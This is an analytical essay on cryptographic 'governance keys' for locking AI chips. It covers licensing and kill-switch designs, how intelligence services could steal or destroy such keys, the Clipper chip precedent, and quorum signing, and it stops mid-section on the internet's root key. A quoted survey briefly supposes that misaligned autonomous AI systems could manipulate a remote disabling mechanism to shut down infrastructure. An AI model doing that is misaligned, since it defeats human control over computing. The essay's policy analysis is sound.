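# AI chip governance keys as targets for intelligence services in a great-power conflict

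## What an AI chip governance key is, and what exists today

AI chips are the processors that train and run advanced AI systems, and most of them are in large data centres. Some proposals for governing AI would build a control into these chips so that they run only while an authority approves of their use, or so that the authority can switch them off remotely. A governance key is the secret cryptographic key used to sign these permissions or shutdown orders so that the chips accept them.

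Suppose that most of the world's AI chips had a lock of this kind, and that the United States and China came close to war over Taiwan. The lawful holder of one secret key could then decide whether millions of chips kept running. An intelligence service that had stolen the key might share that power, and one that had only destroyed the key could still halt many chips. Would rival states prepare such attacks in peacetime, as they might against nuclear command and control (the people, procedures and systems through which leaders order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons)? Would the key give a government a reason to strike first, or a means of blackmail? Does the danger outweigh any safety the key provides?

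No global licensing or disablement key is publicly known to be in service, so the evidence on these questions is indirect. It comes from published designs, systems that resemble a governance key in some respects, strategic theory, and wargames. Some of the answers depend heavily on design details that nobody has settled.

### How a licence works

The proposed locks rely on digital signatures. A signer has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to sign a particular message. Someone with only the public key can check that the signature is genuine but can't produce one. A chip therefore doesn't need to hold a secret to recognise its authority, and a thief who takes it apart finds nothing that would let him sign. This gives a capable attacker a reason to target the private key, which is kept elsewhere, rather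 than the chips.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, works out a lock of this kind in detail. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks. Every block would control some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as addition or the routing of data from one part of the chip to another. For a single block the cycle runs like this:

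1. The block generates a random number that it will use only once (a "nonce") and sends it to the authorizer, probably by way of the chip's owner.
2. The authorizer uses the private key to sign a licence that is valid for that number and no other.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a specified amount to its usage allowance.
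4. Every operation that the block lets through takes one unit off the allowance.
5. At zero, the block halts the logic it controls until a new licence arrives.

The random number stops an owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie puts the chance that a new 128-bit number matches any licence already issued at about one in 10^25, though his inputs yield about one in 10^26, which makes no practical difference. The large number of blocks protects against physical attack, because anyone trying to run an unlicensed chip must defeat most of them without damaging the working circuits packed around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

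The design is a dead-man's switch that stops the chip unless somebody renews its permission. Petrie's reason for this design is that an authority can't reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in an unknown location, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. A smuggler could block that signal by isolating the chip, but gains nothing by isolating a chip that needs regular permission. However, the chip can't detect why permission has failed to arrive, so it halts whether a regulator has withheld licences or the regulator's signing centre has caught fire or come under foreign attack.

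The allowance also resets to zero every time the chip powers on, so a chip with several days of permission left needs a new licence after a restart before it can do any work. In peacetime this is a nuisance at most, but during a war a brief power cut at a data centre would wipe out the reserve meant to carry its chips through an interruption in licensing.

In his calculation about random numbers, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences per block per day. A licensing key (a governance key that signs time-limited or use-limited permissions) would then have to produce two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 every second. Longer licences would reduce that number, and signing in batches might too. Even so, the key would be in use around the clock on machines that process a constant stream of requests from outside, so it could not be kept locked in a vault.

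### A version for chips that already exist

Petrie's hardware blocks would have to be built into new generations of chips. A year earlier, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) had described a cruder lock that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip's basic functions. Two earlier groups of researchers had come up with the general idea, "offline licensing", and Petrie aimed for the simplest version that could work soon.

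In this design, the licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles, for example 10^15, which lasts about a week on a chip running at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second. When the chip starts up, it searches its memory for an unused licence. It checks that the licence is meant for this chip, that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has already used, and that the regulator's signature is genuine. Then it records the serial number, credits the cycles and begins to count down. When the count reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

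An owner could store several of these licences in advance. The 2025 design prevents this by tying each licence to a random number that the chip has just generated. Stockpiled licences make it harder for a regulator to stop a dangerous training run quickly, so Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that old licences have been used before they issue more. But a stockpile could also keep the owner's chips running after an attack on the regulator. How long chips would keep working after the key was lost depends more on whether owners can stockpile licences than on the strength of the cryptography.

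The firmware design also makes the lock depend on the manufacturer's firmware-signing key. The chip reads the regulator's public key from its firmware, and it accepts firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Anyone with the signing key could therefore approve a version that replaces the regulator's key or removes the lock. Petrie warns that an attacker could do this by stealing the signing key or by persuading an employee of the manufacturer to plant a back door. The 2025 design prevents this by wiring the regulator's public key into the circuit, but nobody can change the key afterwards. If a thief obtained the matching private key, chips already in the field would presumably keep accepting the thief's licences for as long as they worked.

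### Licences, stop commands and verification

A licensing key is only one way to govern a chip. A disablement key would sign a command to switch chips off. A chip that never received the command would keep working, so a smuggler could defeat the mechanism by blocking the command, the drawback that led Petrie to the dead-man's switch. But a disablement key might go unused for years, so its holder could keep it offline and under heavy guard, which is hardly possible for a key that signs thousands of licences a second. A mechanism that only verifies cannot control the chip. It may use attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about its identity, software or state, or location verification, which usually estimates where a chip is from the delay of its replies to trusted servers. If the result is suspicious, people have to act on it, for example by sending inspectors or refusing to sell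 the owner more chips.

### Three ways to attack a key

An attacker can steal a governance key, deny it to its lawful holders by destroying it or blocking its use, or cut the channel that carries its messages to the chips. The results vary greatly between types of system.

| System | Theft of the key | Denial of the key | Cutting the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing key | The thief can license any chip, but cannot stop chips that others have licensed | Chips halt as their allowances run out | Chips halt as their allowances run out, until someone restores the channel |
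| Disablement key | The thief can order chips to stop | Chips keep running, and the holder can no longer stop them | Chips beyond the holder's reach keep running |
| Verification only | The thief can forge statements about a chip | Chips keep running, unverified | Chips keep running, unobserved |

Someone who steals a disablement key can switch off the world's AI, but stealing a licensing key lets the thief free chips from control. To stop an enemy's chips in a licensing system, an attacker has to prevent the authorizer from issuing licenses, which doesn't require a copy of the key. In the worst case, a thief copies the licensing key and then destroys every other copy, becoming the only party able to issue licenses.

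Petrie considers all three attacks and suggests mostly standard remedies. To prevent theft, he suggests storing and using keys in special tamper-resistant devices, giving different batches of chips separate keys, and quorum signing, which requires several independent custodians to sign together. He suggests keeping encrypted backups in several distant places in case keys are destroyed, though this somewhat weakens the protection against theft because each backup is another copy to steal. In case the channel is cut, he suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a fallback. He acknowledges that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips.

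Petrie gives these remedies a few lines each and devotes most of his analysis to people who tamper with the chips themselves. His main adversary is a well-funded group outside any government, such as a secret billion-dollar project, that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more. He also considers a harder case, in which a state possesses the chips and openly tries to unlock them. Both adversaries want chips to run, whereas a state that wants to stop someone else's chips would use different methods. Petrie does say that nobody should be able to exploit the security blocks to prevent legitimate use, but he didn't set out to show that the signing service would withstand a hostile intelligence agency, so his paper shouldn't count as evidence that such an agency would fail.

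### What exists in December 2026

Chip manufacturers already hold important keys, such as those used to sign firmware. According to Nvidia documentation quoted by Petrie, a separate security component in the H100 checks the firmware's signature before letting the chip start and can refuse older versions. From this he infers that the H100 has the hardware features his firmware lock needs, though he isn't sure it has enough protected memory to record used licences. He estimates three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version, and about a year until deployment.

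If he is right, a firmware-signing key could become a governance key. For now, it differs from one in two ways that matter in an attack. First, the signature makes a chip accept new firmware but doesn't deliver it, so a thief would still need to get the owner to install the firmware or break into the system that distributes updates. Second, a chip with valid firmware doesn't need a new signature from the manufacturer to keep working, so destroying the key would prevent future updates but wouldn't stop the chips.

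Attestation uses different keys. Each chip signs its statements with its own private key, and the manufacturer keeps a record of the matching public keys. Someone who extracted a chip's private key could impersonate that chip, which would be useful to a smuggler, but the key would give them no control over any other chip.

Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, has built a verification service called Fleet Intelligence on top of this. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs an open-source program on its servers that collects operating data with read-only access and sends the data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On the two latest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also uses cryptographic attestation to confirm that the hardware is authentic and its configuration intact. Nvidia has developed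 software that estimates the chips' location from their operating data and network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

The service began in 2025 as an optional tool for customers. Nvidia then reportedly made it a condition for cloud companies in Southeast Asia seeking official partner status. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia extended the requirement to some cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing, so that US Commerce Department auditors can check which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties for providers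 that fail to comply.

Fleet Intelligence has no switch for turning chips off. Jacobs reported in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the original, voluntary release could not disable chips or alter their behaviour remotely, and that Nvidia chose this to head off fears of a kill switch under its control. The November announcement concerned who must use the tool, and press accounts of it mention no new power to turn chips off. An intelligence service that broke into the system might learn where many AI chips are, which has some value in planning an attack on data centres, but it could not stop the chips through the system.

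US legislation has so far also focused on locating chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill against the smuggling of advanced AI chips, in May 2025. That version would have required a location verification mechanism on export-controlled chips within six months of enactment, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced on 26 March that it had approved a version of the bill, in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). By November the Senate had included the bill in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

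An espionage story gave the bill momentum that month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of a major Nvidia customer in Singapore was a Chinese intelligence asset. According to the report, the former executive was close to Nvidia's chief executive. Beijing calls the allegations unfounded. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone was seeking signing keys.

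On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the bill in the final defence package. People who spoke to Eastland for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* said that his was the last approval needed and that the Chip Security Act and two related bills had changed little. Congress had not yet released the final text or passed the package, although it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

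*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a House text of 28 June 2026, is the closest guide to the bill's final wording. It would have the Commerce Department require that exported AI chips carry, or come with, a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted them. On-site audits would qualify, as would regular confirmations by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, or location checks by trusted servers. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that Commerce chooses among these options, so a chip might satisfy the law without any technical tracking. The bill has also loosened in other ways. The committee's March version required verification "to the maximum extent practicable" and reporting of suspected diversion. The June text ties the verification requirement to Commerce's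 own recommendations and says only that the final rule "may" include a duty to report.

The bill neither requires nor forbids a kill switch. A clause near the end provides that nothing in the section directs the Secretary of Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This prevents anyone from arguing that Congress has ordered the Secretary to impose a kill switch, but it does not prohibit the Secretary from imposing one or restrict manufacturers that choose to build one.

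It is less clear whether the Secretary could impose a kill switch under this bill. The basic requirement is to detect diversion, which a kill switch does not do. Later, within two years of enactment, Commerce must assess possible enhancements, including methods to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, and it may then require those it judges appropriate. A lock that halts unlicensed chips would fit that description. A company challenging such a rule in court would no doubt cite the kill-switch clause as proof that Congress intended something milder, and it might well win. The bill also directs Commerce to examine whether each method would introduce new vulnerabilities and how susceptible it would be to tampering and manipulation, and to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risk. To follow those instructions properly, officials would have to consider who might steal or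 destroy the key.

Even read as broadly as possible, the June text would not produce a global key. It does not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips inside the United States, and it covers only products designed or marketed for data centres. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, the first mechanisms are not due until December 2027. Any enhanced mechanisms resulting from the first assessment could arrive as late as the end of 2030, though Commerce may move faster.

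## The case against creating such a key

The bluntest objection to a remote kill switch comes from Nvidia, which would have to build it into many of the chips concerned. Fortune (2025) reported that China's internet regulator summoned the company on 31 July 2025 over fears that outsiders could track its H20 chips and turn them off. Nvidia replied within a week in a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber, a former US government cybersecurity official according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Reber was writing for Washington as well as Beijing, since some American policymakers wanted the kind of switch that the Chinese suspected.

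In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber calls kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He argues that they violate "defense in depth", the standard computer security rule that engineers should add several layers of protection so that no single flaw can bring down the system. Whoever controls a built-in switch controls every chip that contains it, however carefully the owner has protected everything else. The flaw would also be permanent, because it would sit in the hardware, where the user can't remove it. Reber points out that Nvidia's processors run in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as in AI data centres. When researchers found the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, governments and industry hurried to fix them. Reber objects that a kill-switch mandate would have companies create weaknesses that the law otherwise expects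 them to repair.

Nvidia had money at stake. Washington had recently lifted its ban on H20 exports, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches*. Chinese customers who believed the chips had a hidden switch would have had a good reason to buy elsewhere. Nvidia's financial interest does not refute Reber's argument, but two of his steps are weaker than they look. He argues against "secret" backdoors, whereas regulators would announce a licensing lock openly. Nvidia's chips also already rely on one very sensitive secret, the firmware-signing key, although losing that key would not stop the chips from working.

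The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy group, criticized the original Chip Security Act on similar grounds, fearing that its provisions for further security mechanisms would lead to a kill switch. Its most useful point is that manufacturers sell the same products to American and allied customers, so a mechanism meant to catch smugglers would also sit in government, military and hospital computers. Older chips might keep the first version's weaknesses after the rules changed. The group exaggerates when it warns that attackers could make all semiconductors from US manufacturers useless, because the bill covered only certain advanced chips and the systems containing them.

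Users might fear the key's lawful holder as well as a thief. Two American think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, proposed locks of this kind in January 2024. Castro then objected, in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, that users at home and abroad would worry that the US government could unilaterally shut down their computing clusters. American officials had voiced the same fear about Chinese-made port cranes and internet-connected cars. Better security for the key would not answer this objection, because the lawful holder could still use it.

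### The Clipper chip

Reber and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law cite a precedent from the 1990s. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls, and US officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and designs codes for the US government, hurriedly designed an alternative. The government presented it in April 1993 as the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls strongly while leaving the police a way to listen.

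The method was key escrow, in which a third party stores copies of users' secret keys and releases them when the law allows. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, explains how it worked:

1. Each chip had its own secret "unit key", and two government agencies each held a share of it.
2. For every call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key that encrypted the conversation.
3. Each chip also sent a 128-bit field containing its serial number, a copy of the temporary key encrypted with the unit key, and a 16-bit checksum (a short number, computed from other data, that exposes errors or tampering).
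4. Police who had tapped the line read the serial number, obtained the two shares from the agencies and combined them. They could then recover the temporary key and decrypt the call.

Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that a user could send a false law-enforcement field and still hold an encrypted call with someone using a compliant telephone. Police who opened the field would find meaningless bits. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid field, but it did not have the sender's unit key, so it could test only the field's 16-bit checksum. A random string would pass that test about once in 65,536 attempts, and the user could find one that passed by testing strings on their own chip.

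The flaw Blaze found helped users evade police surveillance. Blaze told The New York Times (1994) that it would not let a third party break into a coded conversation. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law is therefore wrong to write that it "allowed unauthorized access" through the back door. The corresponding danger for AI chips is that an owner could trick a chip into accepting a false licence, the kind of attack that Petrie's designs mainly address. Blaze's discovery is not evidence that a foreign intelligence service could steal the regulator's key.

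NIST (1994), the US standards agency, defended the scheme, replying that Clipper had met its basic design objective and that nobody had to use it. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even with a sounder chip. The growing database of keys would have been a very attractive target for eavesdroppers. Encryption was also becoming almost free in software, while Clipper required special hardware, and AT&T, the only company to bring out a full product, sold it for more than $1,000. The government's main way to promote Clipper was through its export rules, which treated encryption as a munition but would have let Clipper products through. By the end of the decade, it had relaxed those rules and abandoned the scheme.

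Opponents might not be able to count on economics a second time. Free software cannot replace an AI chip, and Petrie's security blocks would take up very little of one. The US government can also use its export controls on the chips as leverage. Foreign customers could still turn to Chinese suppliers, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns, but that is slower and less certain than downloading a program.

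### Why concentrated access attracts attackers

The wider argument against escrow resurfaced after Clipper, when the FBI's director and the British prime minister again called for access to encrypted communications. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015), a reply by fifteen computer scientists and security experts including Blaze, argues that guaranteed access for the police creates "concentrated targets that could attract bad actors". Somebody has to store the credentials, and an attacker who obtains them has the same access as the police. An operation too expensive to mount against one user may be well worth mounting against an office that can unlock all users' data. The office may also employ a corrupt insider or have poor security.

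In one example, Chinese agents broke into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to find out whom the American authorities were watching. A system Google had built to serve lawful investigations became a source for foreign counterintelligence.

Engineers normally protect very valuable credentials by keeping them offline or splitting them among several holders. Abelson and colleagues think neither is practical for police access, because investigators want data quickly. A licensing key that signs thousands of permissions a second would also be impractical to keep offline. Its designers could reduce this problem by issuing licences that last for weeks, but the regulator would then need weeks to stop a chip.

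Chip governance keys differ from escrowed encryption keys in what a thief would gain. A spy who copied the Clipper key database could have decrypted intercepted calls for years without anyone noticing. A stolen licensing key would only let the thief run chips he already has, which would matter greatly to a country under export controls and much less to one with plenty of unrestricted chips. A stolen disablement key yields nothing until the thief uses it, and the first large use would probably reveal the theft. The Clipper database would therefore have been more useful for everyday espionage than either governance key, though an agency preparing for war might well prefer either governance key.

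The escrow debate centred on keeping secrets, so it offers little guidance on keeping a signing service running under attack. If an enemy destroyed a licensing key, the chips would stop when their allowances ran out, whereas destroying the Clipper database would have deprived the police of some wiretaps but left the telephones working.

Electricity meters are a closer precedent for a key that can disable equipment. In *Who controls the off switch?*, Anderson and Fuloria warned in 2010 that utilities were starting to install hundreds of millions of "smart" meters with a remote off switch. The switch was mainly meant to let suppliers move customers who hadn't paid their bills to a prepayment tariff. But in a passage quoted by The Register (2010), they wrote that a hostile government's ideal attack on a country would be to interrupt its citizens' electricity, and the switch offered a way to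 do this without touching a power station. Like a governance key, it would hold no private messages and would serve an administrative purpose, yet it could stop equipment across a whole country. Because the paper is a forecast about a system that was still being built, it supports the logic of the objection more than the likelihood of an attack.

### The capability/vulnerability paradox

The objections so far would apply to attacks by criminals as well as states. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist and former US Air Force officer, gives a reason why rival governments in particular might attack such a system, and do so early. She writes about armed forces that rely on digital networks, not AI chips.

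*Digitally-Enabled Warfare* (Schneider, 2016) illustrates the problem using the SA-3, an air-defence missile system. Its advertised chance of destroying a target is 50% with analogue equipment and between 72% and 99% after a digital upgrade. The upgrade also connects the radar to networks that an enemy can attack, and crews who rely on automatic displays may lose the skill to notice a deception and override it. A military that gives up its manual methods is more powerful while everything works but nearly helpless when its networks fail, a loss it could survive by keeping those methods as a fallback.

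Applied to a governance key, the argument has five premises:

1. A state's military power depends heavily on computing that the key controls, and the state has no adequate fallback. *(Empirical)*
2. A rival can stop that computing by attacking the key, and the state cannot restore it in time. *(Empirical, and dependent on the design)*
3. The attack is more likely to work before the fighting starts than afterwards. *(Empirical)*
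4. The rival expects to lose the war if the computing keeps running. *(Empirical, but about the beliefs of leaders)*
5. A government that thinks war is imminent will favour the move that most improves its chance of winning. *(An assumption about how governments choose, which history can support or undermine)*

A rival that thinks war is imminent has a reason to attack the key first. The reason is weaker if the rival still hopes for peace, because the attack might start the war it wants to avoid.

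If the stronger state's leaders know that their forces can't fight without the system, they also have a reason to destroy the rival's means of attack before the rival uses them. Schneider compares this with oil before the Second World War. Engines made navies far more effective but left them dependent on fuel. A US embargo threatened to immobilise the Japanese navy, which weighed heavily in Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor. An authority that withheld licences from a rival's chips could put the rival in a position similar to Japan's.

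In her 2019 article on the paradox, Schneider writes that "pockets of dangerous instability" arise from the combination of how much a state depends on the new capability and how well its adversaries can exploit the weaknesses. She adds that greater centralisation could strengthen the incentives for instability. A single licensing key for most of the world's AI chips would be an extreme case of centralisation.

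It is uncertain how far the premises hold. In 2016 Schneider judged that few states, if any, were completely dependent on digital systems. She also relied on a consensus that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, though she allowed that new technology might change this. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) describes strong evidence that cyber operations have generally not led to larger conventional conflicts, then considers when they might. This evidence makes it less likely that governments act on every incentive to strike. But the paradox is about the last days before an all-out war between great powers, and the historical record contains no such war.

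### What advocates concede

Some prominent supporters of governing AI through chips accept much of this case. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a survey of how governments could use control over computing power, Sastry and colleagues discuss a chip with a certificate that the regulator must renew. They warn that malicious actors, "or even misaligned autonomous AI systems", could manipulate a remote disabling mechanism to shut down computing infrastructure, which could cause large financial losses and, in some situations, endanger human life. They cite Anderson and Fuloria's paper on electricity meters for the security risk.

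They concede that somebody might exploit the switch, but they don't consider whether a rival state would want to attack it at the start of a war. Their phrase "attractive to bad actors" refers to the stores of information that monitoring chips would create. Still, they conclude that remote enforcement may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high, and then only in a limited set of cases. Reber would never accept a kill switch, so his disagreement with them is mainly about whether any danger from AI could be great enough to justify one.

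Advocates of a governance key give rapid enforcement as an example of a suitable use, presumably in cases such as a dangerous training run that a regulator needs to stop at once. But Abelson and colleagues doubted that anyone could keep police keys offline or split them among several holders, because police would need to use them quickly. If the same holds for AI chips, a governance key would be hardest to protect in the cases where its advocates think it most justified.

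## The case for a key under divided control

A government can stop the AI chips on its own territory without a cryptographic key by cutting off their electricity. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists this as an emergency measure and notes that it would also shut down any other important computing in the same building. Remote shutdown seems harder to them, because manufacturers would probably have to harden the chips and build in something like an operating licence, and a licence that resists an adversary may be difficult to design. The case for a governance key therefore rests on chips that the authorities can't unplug, either because smugglers or thieves have them or because they are in a country whose government won't help.

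*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to create, while officials may need years to expose one. Monitoring software might now reveal that the chips had moved, but it would not disable them. A chip that needs regular licences would stop working without a new one, in China or anywhere else, and a smuggler who expected this would have less reason to buy it.

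The key would also let governments restrict chips they had already allowed. Petrie imagines a leading laboratory discovering that a typical way of developing AI produces power-seeking systems that can develop bioweapons. An export ban imposed that day would not affect chips sold the year before. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls licensing a "controllable pause button" because governments or an international body could use it to halt large-scale development after the hardware was in use.

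Neither purpose obviously requires a lock on every chip. Petrie calls physical control of data centres the most straightforward method of governance, and wants the lock because commercial and strategic pressures put chips in places with little oversight. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest licences for exports to countries where theft or re-export is especially likely. If governments left the lock out of chips in closely guarded data centres, an attack on the key would affect far fewer chips. Smugglers would then try to buy the exempt chips, so the exemption would work only if officials could keep track of those chips.

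### Petrie's protections

In response to the charge that a kill switch creates a single point of failure, Petrie proposes dividing the key and duplicating whatever can't be divided. He would keep it in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that store a key and sign with it internally. An intruder on the authorizer's network couldn't simply copy the key, but might still get the module to sign their own requests until somebody noticed. Some modules, including those that guard an important internet key, destroy the key if they detect tampering (APNIC, *Signing the root in public*, 2025). This helps prevent theft, but an attacker who only wanted the key gone could trigger the mechanism on purpose.

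That makes Petrie's distant, encrypted backups important. A burglar who took one copy couldn't use it. But the authority would also have to guard the secret that decrypts the copies, and losing that secret would make every backup useless.

Separate keys for separate batches of chips limit the damage from any one theft. Suppose that ten equal batches each have their own key, and that each key independently has a 1% chance of being stolen. A thief then has about a 9.6% chance of getting at least one key and a negligible chance of getting all ten, compared with a 1% chance of getting a single key that governs every chip. On average he gains control of 1% of the chips either way, so batch keys don't reduce the expected loss. They replace a small chance of losing everything with a larger chance of losing a tenth, which is better if the main fear is that someone could control most of the world's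 AI computing power. This benefit is lost if the authority keeps all ten keys in the same module.

Licences that last for days, Petrie's remaining measure, give the authority time to restore a broken connection.

A designer could also limit the damage if all these safeguards fail. O'Gara and colleagues mention chips that slow down, rather than stop, when a licence runs out. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses the flexHEG, a proposed tamper-resistant processor that verifies or enforces rules on an AI chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest that it might always allow any computation on a sufficiently small cluster, as well as certain approved work, such as running models that the authorities have confirmed to be safe. Hospitals and banks could then keep using much of their AI if the key were lost. Aarne and Petrie expect such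 a fallback to be very hard to build into early versions. Smugglers could use it too, so it couldn't allow anything that the lock is meant to prevent.

### How many custodians must sign

Quorum signing is the most important of Petrie's measures, and simple arithmetic shows how much it can do. Under an m-of-n rule, a chip accepts a message only if m of the n custodians have signed it. A thief must therefore compromise m custodians. An attacker who wants to prevent signing must leave fewer than m of them able to sign, which means disabling n − m + 1. Adding the two thresholds gives

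m + (n − m + 1) = n + 1

so with a fixed number of custodians, every increase in the number a thief needs lowers the number a saboteur needs by the same amount.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 10% chance of compromising each of five custodians, independently of the others. If the chance for each custodian is p, the chance of compromising at least k of n custodians is the sum of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for i from k to n, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i custodians from n.

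| Rule | Custodians needed for theft | Chance of theft | Custodians needed for denial | Chance of denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 41% | 5 | 0.001% |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 8.1% | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 0.9% | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 0.05% | 2 | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 0.001% | 1 | 41% |

A lone custodian would face a 10% chance of each, so the 3-of-5 rule cuts both risks by more than a factor of ten. Adding custodians cuts them further, to about 0.3% each under a 4-of-7 rule. This works only while each custodian is more likely to resist an attack than to succumb to it, and in a war an attacker may find it much easier to destroy a signing centre than to copy its key secretly. If the chance of disabling each custodian were 30%, the 3-of-5 rule would fail about 16% of the time.

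The best number of required signatures depends on what the key does. Chips stop working if a licensing key becomes unavailable, so a designer who mainly feared a wartime shutdown would require few signatures. Theft is the greater danger for a disablement key, so its designer would require many signatures and accept that one missing custodian might block a justified shutdown.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a 1-of-n rule for licences, under which a signature from any one of several major states would be enough. Disabling anyone's chips would effectively require all of those states to refuse. In the five-custodian example the risk of denial falls to 0.001%, but a thief needs only the worst-guarded key. Any of the states could also license whichever chips it liked. If China were one of them, it could license chips smuggled into China, so the lock would no longer serve to enforce export controls. It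 would still protect against groups that no major state will shelter, such as terrorists or a renegade company.

The 1-of-n rule also conflicts with another use that Aarne and Petrie propose. They worry that a government might evade an agreement by claiming that some of its chips are missing, and suggest that verifiably refusing to license those chips would restore confidence. But under this rule, the government that "lost" the chips could secretly license them itself.

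For changes to the rules that chips enforce, Aarne and Petrie partly avoid the trade-off by using different quorums for different messages. Every approving state would have to sign a new set of rules, but perhaps a single state could extend the life of the existing set, so a disagreement would not lock the world's chips. However, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones in its own data centres. Requiring a majority for extensions would make this harder, but with only three approving states, two could then threaten to withhold an extension from the third.

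### When custodians fail together

The percentages in the table assume that compromising one custodian does not make the others more likely to be compromised. If there is also a 1% chance that a shared flaw gives the attacker all five at once, the chance of theft under the 3-of-5 rule roughly doubles, to 1.8%. Under the 5-of-5 rule, it rises from 0.001% to about 1%. A strict quorum therefore adds very little protection if its members all buy the same security module.

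Designers can create shared weaknesses while solving other problems. To stop a state from secretly signing two conflicting sets of rules, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's private key inside a flexHEG processor, which would number everything it signed. All the keys would then sit in hardware of the same design, so an agency that broke into one processor could probably break into the rest. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) suggests that manufacturers could distribute approved licences from their existing servers to save the regulator work. An attacker who brought down those servers would cut off the licences no matter how many regulators had signed them.

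Software may be the hardest thing to separate. Petrie's later design could need some 23,000 signatures a second, and a 3-of-5 rule would triple that. Officials could not review so many approvals, so each custodian would need a computer to decide which chips qualified. If all five took their list of qualifying chips from one database, an intruder who altered the list would receive five genuine signatures without stealing a key. The custodians would have to keep their own records, write their own software and avoid hiring the same contractors to maintain it. Even then, an agency skilled enough to defeat one custodian would be more dangerous to the others than the 10% figure implies.

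Aarne and Petrie consider having two rival blocs each build a processor for the chip, with the device locking if the processors' outputs disagree. This resembles 2-of-2 signing because both must agree. Neither bloc could then easily exploit a back door in its own processor, but this diversity also means that a fault in either processor could stop the chip.

A quorum also can't protect a chip that accepts forged signatures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions approval by several parties as a way to reduce the risks of enforcement through chips, but says it is doubtful that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips will prove robust. If those features were flawed, governments might have to replace millions of expensive chips.

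### The internet's root key

The best-documented working example of divided custody protects the Domain Name System, which translates internet names into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that the servers looking up names can detect forged answers. Trust in these signatures starts from a single root key. A subsidiary of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, manages this key and publishes its procedures through the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA).

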